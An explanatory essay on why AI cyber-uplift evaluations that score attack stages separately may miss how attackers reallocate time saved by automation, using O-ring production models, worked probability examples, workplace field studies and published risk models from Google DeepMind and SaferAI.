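# Why stage-by-stage uplift evaluations can miss how attackers reallocate freed effort

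## What uplift evaluations measure and how attacks are divided into stages

AI companies and government institutes test new AI systems for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Many of these tests split an attack into parts and score the system on each part separately. But when an AI system takes over one part, the attackers have more time for the rest, so the whole attack may improve by more than any single score shows.

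Suppose an attacker who wants to break into a company's network starts by collecting public information about the company. An AI system can do this as well as the attacker, but no better, and it can't help with any later stage. An evaluator who compares the system's work with the attacker's at each stage finds no uplift. But the attacker can now give this long job to the system and spend the time saved on the stages that usually go wrong.

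The example depends on two assumptions, and neither always holds. The first is that the evaluator scores the quality of the work and ignores how long it took. Some evaluators do count time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists time to completion among its proposed measures. Timing the work would have shown the hours saved on the collecting, but not what the person then did with them. The second assumption is that the later parts go better when someone works on them for longer. If they don't, the extra time doesn't help the attacker and the low scores were right.

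### The basic terms

*Uplift* is the change in what an actor achieves with an AI system compared with the tools the actor already had. A system that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if the topic is alarming. Company rules reflect this comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has collected its members' definitions of dangerous cyber capability, and Amazon's refers to uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

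A *stage* is one part of an attack, such as reconnaissance or gaining first access, as defined by a published framework. A *campaign* is the whole effort from choosing a target to causing the harm, including the work people do. A *stage-scored evaluation* scores performance on each stage separately and reports those scores or their average. *End-to-end completion* means reaching the final goal of a multi-step task.

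*Effort reallocation* means shifting time or attention saved at one stage to other stages, as in the example. The person in the example could use the free hours to improve one attack, or to carry out several more attacks of the same quality as before. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which raises the scale and speed of attacks.

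Whether reallocation helps depends on the *bottleneck*, the stage that most limits the campaign's success. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any stage that poses significant hurdles to the attacker, so one attack can have several. A *fixed stage* is one where spending more time does not raise the attacker's chance of success. Reallocation gains the attacker little if the bottleneck is a fixed stage, but it may gain a lot if the bottleneck responds to effort. It may gain even more where the stages have *complementarity*, meaning that better work at one stage raises the value of good work at the others. An extreme version is O-ring production, an economic model in which one bad task spoils the whole product.

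### Two ways of dividing a cyberattack

Evaluators of cyber risk often borrow their stages from one of two frameworks built for defenders. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes an intrusion as a chain of seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete all seven in order, so a defender can stop that attempt by blocking any one stage. The other framework is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. It groups actions by tactic, meaning the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting into a network or stealing data. MITRE's current list for company networks has fifteen tactics, and an attacker need not pursue them all or follow the listed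 order.

These divisions are conventions, and a score can depend on them. In April 2026, MITRE split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two (*Updates*, 2026). If an evaluator averaged scores across tactics with equal weights, the split would have raised that area's weight from one fourteenth to two fifteenths, even though no AI system had changed.

A score for one stage of the chain can also overstate the danger. Hutchins and colleagues argue that even a major improvement at one stage does not help the attacker if defenders already recognise what the attacker reuses at the others. Their paper uses "campaign" for a series of intrusions, perhaps over years, that analysts link to the same attacker. A campaign in the narrower sense, with one target and one outcome, is easier to measure.

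### Four instruments and what each holds constant

The designers of an experiment can learn only about the factors they allow to vary. Four kinds of method provide evidence about uplift, and the people who use them hold quite different factors constant.

The simplest evaluations test a model on single tasks, such as a list of questions or a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must solve a small security puzzle inside an isolated environment. The evaluator keeps the task, goal and starting position the same and swaps one model for another. Automatic grading makes these tests quick to repeat, but the Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses. Developers give their models different tools and prompts, which makes results from two companies hard to compare, and a model's training data may include the published solutions. Real attackers also work under more ambiguous conditions than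 a model explicitly told to find a flag.

Single-task tests have a more basic problem for studying saved effort, because each task starts afresh. A system that finishes its reconnaissance task in a minute gets no more time for the next task than one that took all day, and the test includes no person who could spend the saved time elsewhere. The skills the Forum lists as commonly tested, including reconnaissance, social engineering and network operations, correspond fairly closely to stages, so a set of these tests easily becomes a stage-scored evaluation.

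A *human uplift trial* compares people who have AI assistance with people who do not. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average, and give both the same task. The comparison group can keep ordinary tools such as search engines, so the result matches the definition of uplift much more closely than a model's score alone does.

Of the four instruments, this is the one that could observe a person moving effort between stages. Whether a given trial does so depends on its design:

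- The task has to run through several stages.
- Participants need one overall time budget that they can divide as they like. A separate time limit for each stage rules out the behaviour in question.
- The researchers have to record where the time goes. Without that record, a trial could still pick up the benefit of reallocation in the final result, but nobody could tell it apart from better advice at each stage.

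A *cyber range* is an isolated simulated network in which someone can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The network stays the same from run to run, while the model and its path through the network vary. Because each step leads to the next, researchers can measure end-to-end completion and see whether an AI agent uses more of its computing budget on one step than on another. This is a kind of reallocation, but it doesn't involve human effort, because the usual run has no human operator whose hours the agent could save. The Forum notes that defenders are missing as well. Researchers could run a human uplift trial in this more realistic setting by putting people into a range, some with AI and some without.

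The last instrument is the risk model based on expert judgement, which involves no attack. The modeller lists the stages, asks experts how much each one costs or how likely it is to succeed, and works out what would change if AI reduced the cost of some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the stages in historical attacks. The structure of the attack stays fixed while the estimates vary. A risk model can represent reallocation if the modeller adds a rule for how attackers spend the time they save. That rule is an assumption, because modellers do not observe reallocation, and the numbers for it would have to come from another source, most likely trials.

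Red-teaming, in which security experts probe a model by hand, falls between these types. An expert may well notice having more time for the difficult work, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much that extra time helped.

### Why the answer matters for safeguards

AI companies tie their precautions to *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most of its members' cybersecurity thresholds are variations on two kinds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an entire attack by itself. Both kinds concern whole attacks. Microsoft's "High" level, for instance, is about a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability to create and conduct highly disruptive attacks, and Meta's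 first cyber threshold is the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network.

Much of the evidence comes from testing parts of an attack separately. The Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model performs any of five tasks significantly better than other available resources. Four of the tasks are parts of an attack, such as planning it or developing malware, and only the fifth is a complete attack. The Forum warns against viewing these capabilities in isolation and asks developers to consider how they interact. But because every item on the list describes what the model can do, developers can easily overlook interactions that depend on how attackers spend their time, such as when time saved on one task goes into another.

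The choice of tasks adds to the problem. According to the Forum, developers can identify the steps that most hold attackers back and direct their safety resources there. This is sensible when resources are limited, but it draws attention away from the easy, slow stage in the opening example, which matters only because it takes up attackers' time.

Under OpenAI's rules, such judgements can determine whether a system must have safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High, for a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for one that could open unprecedented new pathways. A system at the High level must have safeguards. In the cyber wording that the Forum reproduces, a model is at that level if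 it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The wording lists two ways of doing this: automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It introduces them with "including", which suggests that there may be others.

If an operation is limited by the working time of skilled people, a system that takes over their routine work might remove a bottleneck to scaling without being good at any difficult stage. An evaluator could not tell from a table of stage scores whether it had done so.

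OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed its evaluations closely. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1 OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) linked directly to that finding. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then preparing another version of its framework.

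Astra received its designation because of what it can do without a person guiding each step, so the decision did not depend on how people use the time it saves them. Low stage scores are a concern mainly for weaker systems, which still need people for part of the work. A company might release such a system with lighter safeguards because no single stage score was high.

A low score does not by itself establish that a model is below a threshold. The Forum advises companies to weigh several evaluations together, and acknowledges that applying words such as "significant" still requires judgement. Using different kinds of evidence can make up for the gaps in each, provided they do not all have the same gap. Adding more stage-scored tests does not help to show how people use the time they save, because none of these tests measure it.

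The thresholds in most of the frameworks focus on uplift to low-skilled actors. The Forum observes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled and well-resourced groups, who may get less immediate value from AI tools. Stage scores would tend to support that view, since a tool that only equals an expert shows no gain over the expert. But saved time is probably most useful to someone who can already do the remaining stages well, because extra time doesn't give a novice the skill to do them.

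## What economics says about effort freed by automation

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend the freed time on the others. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that automates expense reports for academic economists. Much of the same arithmetic applies to attackers, who also have limited hours to divide among several tasks.

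The value of the freed time depends on how the tasks combine. If their contributions to the result add up, extra time on one task increases only that task's contribution. If their contributions multiply, improving one task also makes the others worth more.

### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which every task has to go well for the product to have its full value. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

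A firm in the model makes a product in *n* tasks. Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task, *q*, as the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to remain after that worker has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It could equally describe someone whose work always costs the product 5% of its value. Kremer assumes that mistakes at different tasks are independent of each other. Expected output is then

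k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where *k* is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if every task went perfectly. Only the part in brackets matters for attacks. If *q* is the chance that a stage succeeds, the part in brackets is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

Because the task qualities are multiplied together, the tasks are complements, meaning that improving one raises output more when the others are done well. Suppose a worker raises *q* by 0.1 at one of four tasks. If the other three each have a quality of 0.5, the product of all four rises by 0.0125. If the other three each have a quality of 0.9, it rises by about 0.073, nearly six times as much. The average of the four scores would rise by 0.025 in both cases. Kremer gives the example of quality halving at two tasks, which reduces both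 output and the benefit of improving any other task by 75%.

The model also handles the problem that the division into stages is a convention. In Kremer's example, one can treat a waiter's job as a single task with a quality of 0.97, or split it into order-taking, serving and handling the bill, each with a quality of about 0.99. The product is 0.97 either way. An average would rise from 0.97 to 0.99 just because the job was divided differently, much as MITRE's splitting of a tactic could shift the weights in an average score.

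It is less clear how well Kremer's model describes an attack. It fits the seven-stage chain of Hutchins and colleagues, in which the attacker has to complete every stage, better than it fits a catalogue of tactics from which attackers choose. The model also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. If a well-defended target is hard at every stage, failures tend to occur together, and multiplying the average success rates of the stages gives the wrong success rate for the whole attack. Even for ordinary firms, Kremer's evidence is indirect. He shows that the model fits several known facts, such as the higher pay of secretaries at investment banks, but accepts that each of these facts may have other causes.

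Each worker in Kremer's model has a given level of skill and, for simplicity, does a single task. No worker has spare hours to move to another task.

### Adding a limited amount of time

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities multiply as in Kremer's model. If a machine takes over a task at some given quality, the worker divides the same total time among the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

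Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the steps. The worker has *h* hours and *n* tasks, and the quality of a task is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. An equal split is best because all the tasks respond to time in the same way. Each one gets *h/n* hours, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ. Then a machine takes over *k* of the tasks at quality θ. Each of the others now gets *h/(n−k)* hours, and output becomes

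θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

This is more than before if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The first term on the right is the quality the worker used to achieve. The second is below 1 whenever the worker still does some tasks. So output can rise even if the machine does its tasks somewhat worse than the worker did, as Imas points out.

The same formulas imply a limit on the effect. If a machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker, output rises by a factor of (n/(n−1))^(n−1), where n is the number of tasks in the job. This factor is 2 for a job with two tasks and 2.37 for a job with four, and it stays below 2.72 however many tasks there are. Output could rise by more only if the machine did the task better than the worker or took over more than one task, or if the quality of tasks rose more than in proportion to the time spent on them.

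Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the linear exposure indices behind many job forecasts overstate how much labour AI will displace. These indices estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, then combine the estimates with a linear formula such as a weighted average. Reading such an index as a forecast of job losses means treating the exposed tasks as lost work and assuming that the value of the other tasks stays the same. But if tasks are complements, the worker's extra attention makes the remaining ones more valuable, and labour income can rise.

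A stage-scored evaluation has the same gap, because it leaves out any improvement in the work that people still do. This omission makes the loss of work look too large in a labour forecast, but makes the danger look too small in an evaluation of attacks, where higher output means more harm. The argument about attacks also needs one step fewer. Imas explains that whether more productive workers keep their jobs depends on whether customers buy more when prices fall, whereas an attacker's success rate doesn't depend on customers.

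### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An attempt has four stages, and the attacker has 40 hours. The quality of a stage, meaning its chance of success, is the hours spent on it divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. With an equal split, each stage gets 10 hours and has a quality of 0.5, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625.

Now suppose a machine can do one of the four stages at a quality of 0.5. It matches the attacker on that stage and can't do the other three, so testing each stage separately shows no gain. But the attacker can now spend all 40 hours on the other three stages. Each gets 13.3 hours and reaches a quality of 0.667. The chance of success rises to 0.5 × 0.667³, or 0.148, which is 2.37 times what it was.

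A worse machine would help too. A machine with a quality of 0.3 would score below the attacker in a stage test, but the attempt would succeed with a probability of 0.089, or 1.42 times the original chance. Any quality above 0.21 raises the chance of success. An evaluator who starts to worry only when the machine beats the person it replaces would therefore miss the entire rise from 0.0625 to 0.148, because the machine is no better than the person throughout that range.

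Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return to automating others. Suppose the machine can do a second stage at 0.5. The attacker then has 20 hours for each of the last two stages, does both perfectly, and succeeds with a probability of 0.25. That is four times the starting figure, still with no gain in any stage test. However, the machine needs a quality of at least 0.30 to be worth using at the second stage, because the attacker now has more time for that stage than at the start and does it better. Handing over a third stage at 0.5 would halve the chance of success, because the attacker already does that stage perfectly.

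An attacker who is half as productive, and whose machine only matches that lower standard, also becomes 2.37 times as likely to succeed, but the chance rises only from 0.004 to 0.009. Extra time can't improve the work of an expert who needs only 10 hours to do a stage perfectly, and using a machine at 0.5 would make that expert's attempt worse. Saved time therefore raises the chance of success most, in absolute terms, for people who are competent but short of time.

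The argument holds only if the attacker is short of time. Without the machine, the attacker in the example could still reach a quality of 1 at every stage by working for 80 hours. If nothing prevents that, the machine saves labour, which may still matter, but it doesn't make a previously impossible attack possible.

### Better attempts or more attempts

The attacker could also keep spending 10 hours on each remaining stage and use the saved time to start again sooner. An attempt now takes 30 hours of work instead of 40, so the attacker can make 1.33 times as many attempts in the same period. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, so the expected number of successes also rises by a factor of 1.33. This is the throughput uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish from capability uplift.

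Kremer makes a similar distinction for firms. They can repeat the whole production process as often as they like, but within one run they can't replace quality with quantity, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. In the example, better attempts gain more than extra attempts because the improvements at three stages multiply, while extra attempts only add up.

Which use of the saved hours is better depends on how strongly quality responds to time. The example generously assumes that doubling the time on a stage doubles its quality. If quality instead rises with the square root of time, moving the saved hours to the other three stages raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.54, still more than the 1.33 from making more attempts. The two uses are equal when doubling the time on a stage improves its quality by about 26%. Below that, making more attempts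 yields more expected successes.

Extra attempts help only if each one has a fresh chance of success. If the first attempt failed because the target wasn't vulnerable, a second one against the same target will probably fail for the same reason. The example also assumes that every attempt takes the full number of hours. Kremer describes a variant in which workers produce an item in sequence and stop once they notice that someone has spoiled it. An attacker who could abandon failing attempts early would fit more attempts into the same time, with or without the machine.

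### When reallocation gains little

If one of the three stages left to the attacker is fixed at a 0.1 chance of success, the whole attempt can succeed at most 10% of the time, even if every other stage is perfect. The automated stage also limits the whole attempt to a 50% chance of success, unless the attacker improves on the machine's work.

A ceiling doesn't remove the relative gain, though. If the fixed stage still takes its 10 hours, the saved time goes to the two other stages, and the chance of success rises from 0.0125 to 0.028. That is still more than double, although the attempt nearly always fails. The relative gain disappears only when none of the remaining stages respond to time:

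| Remaining stages that respond to time | Hours for each of them | Quality of each | Gain over working without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 2.37 times |
| 2 | 15 | 0.75 | 2.25 times |
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 times |
| 0 | none | no change | none |

The two measures can lead an evaluator to different conclusions. A doubling from 0.0125 may leave a system well below any threshold a company cares about, while a doubling from 0.2 may not. If all the remaining stages are fixed, the attacker gains nothing by reallocating effort among them, and the low stage scores accurately reflect the quality of an attempt, although the attacker can still make more attempts. Laboratory biology may contain fixed stages if the obstacle is a lack of practical skill that a few more hours can't supply.

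The claim that stage scores understate the whole therefore needs three conditions:

- The stages are complements. If the result were just the average of the four qualities, the gain in the example would be 1.25 times instead of 2.37.
- Effort can move between stages. The person who saves the time must be able to use it on another stage, or pass the work to someone who can.
- The stages that receive the extra effort respond to it.

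More complementarity between stages does not always help the attacker. If an attempt were only as good as its weakest stage, the machine's 0.5 would limit the whole attempt to 0.5, and extra work on the other stages would be wasted. To do better, the attacker would have to put some of the saved time back into the stage the machine had taken over.

### How other models treat freed labour

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, includes two opposite assumptions about what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. Under "perfect reallocation", they move smoothly to the remaining tasks, while under "complete displacement" they leave the labour force for good. In the attack example, perfect reallocation corresponds to the success rate of 0.148. Under complete displacement, the 10 saved hours go unused and the rate stays at the 0.0625 implied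 by the stage scores.

Epoch AI models only these extremes, because anything in between would require assigning workers to tasks by both their current productivity and the expected timing of future automation. An intermediate case is easier to calculate for a single attempt. An attacker who uses only five of the ten saved hours productively gets a gain of 1.59 times. That figure is probably more realistic than either extreme, but finding the fraction of saved hours that attackers use productively requires observation.

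Reallocation also matters only while people still do part of the work. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two complementary sub-tasks, and assumes that people and machines can move freely to any sub-task they can do. If machines can do only one sub-task, better machines make human work on the other more valuable, until human work becomes the bottleneck. If machines can do both, the effect reverses and human work loses its importance. For attacks, this suggests that stage-by-stage tests miss the gain from saved effort only while automation is partial. Once a system can carry out a whole attack, an end-to-end test shows most of what matters.

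*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also starts from tasks that depend on each other, but attributes the gain to which tasks are next to each other. It describes production as a fixed sequence of steps. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, with a person checking only the output of the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks an AI system to run an analysis and draft a report on it. Checking the report takes the same effort whether the AI or the data scientist ran the analysis. Adding the analysis to the chain therefore requires no extra checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

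Giving a middle step to a person, however, breaks the chain and adds another point at which someone has to check or do the work. A firm may therefore leave a step to AI even when a person would do it better. This is a separate reason to distrust stage scores. Two AI systems with the same average score could save people very different amounts of time if one is good at neighbouring stages and the other at scattered ones.

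Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on where people use AI. The steps AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. When workflows have the same share of steps open to AI, AI does less of the work in those where the steps are scattered. Some of the evidence relies on a language model to put tasks in order, but the pattern also holds for business processes that practitioners had documented. The findings don't show what people did with the time they saved, but they do give a reason not to count a whole stage as saved. If checking the AI's work takes five of the ten hours in the attack example, the gain is again 1.59 times.

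### Where saved time goes in lawful work

The models leave open whether people really move their effort in this way. The clearest test is a field experiment in four outlets of a Singapore supermarket group, reported in *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023). Cashiers normally scan purchases and collect payment, but at some counters machines took the payment. Cashiers rotated between the two kinds of counter, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without the job of collecting payment.

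A counter serves customers faster when a machine takes payment, even if the cashier scans no faster. Gong and Png therefore looked only at scanning, which cashiers still did themselves. Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when the machine handled payment, and those who were slower at the ordinary counters improved the most.

Gong and Png explain their result more by mental strain than by time. Two tasks can draw on the same limited mental energy, and switching between them takes effort. Consistent with this, cashiers at the ordinary counters who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment. If the same is true of attackers, a tool could improve their work at other stages even when it saves almost no measurable time. Gong and Png acknowledge that they can't fully rule out differences in customer behavior between the two counters. They also can't separate the effect of the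 machine from the effect of having only one task. This second problem is minor for reallocation, since having fewer tasks is the mechanism in question. A more serious limit is that the study measured speed on a simple task that plainly responds to effort.

The evidence from office work is more mixed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week than those without it. Among those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%.

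The researchers could see some of what replaced the email. Regular users spent 0.8 hours less on email outside working hours and gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any email activity. That gain is weak evidence for the focus mechanism, because a person who spends less time on email will almost automatically have more concentration time, whatever else they do.

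Other kinds of work hardly changed. Workers spent the same amount of time in meetings and completed the same number of documents. Regular users spent about 15 more minutes a week in Word, but this increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also finished documents written with colleagues about 25% sooner, which is the only result that hints at a wider benefit. Even this could come from Copilot's direct help with the documents rather than from the time saved on email.

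A 2026 update of the study found a smaller saving for users. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, workers who used the tool in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week on email, or 17%. The average saving for everyone offered access was 1.4 hours, or 12%. That average barely changed from the earlier version, so the smaller figure for users probably reflects a broader definition of who counts as a user. The update again found no clear change in how many tasks people did or in what kinds of work they took on.

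Dillon and colleagues think that workers changed what they could change alone. Anyone can handle email differently, but shortening meetings or taking on new responsibilities requires agreement from colleagues, few of whom had Copilot. Workers with more licensed colleagues did not behave significantly differently, although even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. An attacker working alone needs nobody's agreement to move freed time to another stage, but a group with settled roles might respond more like the office workers, at least at first.

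The study also can't rule out the kind of improvement that the O-ring models predict. Microsoft's data recorded actions such as opening an email or editing a document, but not what the emails or documents contained. If workers used the extra hours to write better documents but not more of them, the data wouldn't show the improvement.

Dillon and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied the Danish labour market more broadly, found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on workers' earnings or hours, even though 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. Workers may still have reallocated their time, because moving an hour from one task to another leaves total hours unchanged. A large rise in output is harder to reconcile with unchanged earnings, unless employers kept the gains. The simplest explanation is that early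 chatbots saved most people too little time for the effect to show up in pay.

People may also spend saved time on something other than the bottleneck. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to speed up documentation and routine debugging, then spends the extra time refining a tool because the work is enjoyable. Saved time can also go back into the same task, since a task that takes less time may be worth doing more of. Attackers could do either. They may also care more than most employees whether the final result works, which would push them towards the stages that matter, but we can't tell from studies of office workers.

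Gans argues that researchers should combine exposure scores with records of how workers divide their time before and after adopting AI, and with measures of quality for the remaining tasks. The field studies each have only part of this data. Gong and Png measured only speed at the remaining task. Dillon and colleagues tracked time across many activities but did not observe the quality of the work.

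## Tests and risk models that treat stages separately

Evaluators of cyber risk have tried two ways of combining estimates for separate stages into one for a whole attack. Google DeepMind added up the stages' costs, while SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, multiplied their probabilities of success. The choice of method partly determines whether the result reflects time saved at an easy stage.

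### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for attack stages that used to demand a lot of them. They propose to track these requirements the way statisticians track inflation, using a basket of attacks instead of a basket of goods.

To fill it, they analysed records of major breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The catalogue shows what attackers tried to do with AI, but not how much it helped.

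To find the bottlenecks in these attacks, ten of Google's offensive security experts looked at thirteen well-known cases, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two cases and estimated how many days and how much money a security specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI, would need to repeat each stage. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

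They then tested the skills that the bottlenecks require, using 50 security challenges from the company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that no model could have seen the answers in training. In the last step, the evaluator turns the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more a model could lower the cost of the attacks in the basket.

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often failed because it made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model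 could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

That result is now out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, a public set of about 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in May 2024. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical.

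### What a cost score counts

The 10% rule is useful for studying saved effort because the experts counted days of work, so a stage that is slow but not especially hard can still qualify. Reconnaissance was one of the most common bottlenecks in their estimates and took 19% of the resources on average, but an evaluator who looked only for difficult stages might have left it out. The slow information-gathering job in the opening example would probably qualify.

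The published test results lose some of this advantage because they are success rates rather than times. The model had up to 30 interactions per challenge and either found the flag or didn't. The results don't show how many hours of work a success would have saved a person.

Even a score that counted all the effort in an attempt would treat the saved hours only as a reduction in effort per attempt. In the four-stage attack from the previous section, where the machine saves ten hours, such a score would capture the 1.33-fold gain from making more attempts but not the 2.37-fold gain from making better ones.

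Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as costs change, so they propose to keep updating the basket, the bottlenecks and the tests. A price index with a fixed basket has a similar problem, because it ignores that people buy a different mix of goods once prices change. Updating the basket corrects the error, but only after the new behaviour has appeared in the data. Until then, each test measures performance at a bottleneck that experts identified in attacks carried out without AI. A few of the 50 challenges involve a simulated network and need several skills, but they are still separate single-task tests.

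Testing at the bottlenecks reduces the error, because an evaluator who tests the stages that take the most effort is less likely to overlook a large saving. But smaller savings in the untested stages can still add up. Suppose three stages each take 9% of the effort. None counts as a bottleneck, so an evaluator following the rule need not test them, yet a system that took over all three would free 27% of the attacker's effort.

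The bottlenecks also depend on who is attacking. The cost estimates are for a median specialist at Google, and a less skilled criminal group might spend its time quite differently. The bottlenecks could also shift once AI reduces the effort that some stages require.

### SaferAI's nine risk models

Murray and colleagues wanted to measure harm directly, in dollars per year. Each of their nine risk models multiplies four factors:

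expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt

The nine scenarios run from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe SaferAI's general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They note that possible attackers, targets and types of attack could form 560 combinations, so they kept only the realistic and important ones.

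The third factor is where the stages come in. Murray and colleagues went through the fourteen tactics that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue then contained and included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker succeeds at every included tactic. With *s*₁ for success at the first tactic, *s*₂ for success at the second, and so on, the chance is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

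The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance of succeeding at the second tactic given success at the first. The formula has the same multiplicative form as the O-ring model, but it can better account for failures that tend to occur together, which is a weakness of that model. This works only if the experts actually estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the one before.

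In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues set the chance of success at reconnaissance to 100%, because an attacker who fails to prepare never starts the attack. These failures reduce the number of attempts instead. Better preparation should raise the chances of success at later steps, so an expert who keeps this in mind could count some of AI's benefits to reconnaissance even though that step's own probability never changes. The model allows this but doesn't require it.

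The two organisations also disagree about what makes a bottleneck. Google DeepMind uses cost, while Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that likelihood can identify bottlenecks too and may work across more kinds of risk. Likelihood is a reasonable measure for finding the step where attacks usually fail, but it can miss a step that takes a lot of effort. If attackers complete a step 95% of the time but need a hundred hours to do it, the step is one of the easiest by likelihood, though it may be the largest by cost.

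To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues also didn't ask them how AI would change any step where attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. This matters little for the chance of success at those steps, since 0.85 can rise by a factor of at most 1.18. But AI could still save attackers time there, and those steps may be where they have the most routine work to hand over.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

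Nobody has records of how often each step succeeds with a given AI system, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate it, first in a pilot study. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered one step of one scenario: a criminal group's attempt to create and deploy malware against a large company. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, then showed them five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI system could solve.

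Seven experts answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop, but the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood the questions. The other five put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and at 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. If everything else in the scenario stayed the same, these changes would multiply the expected damage by 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and by 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

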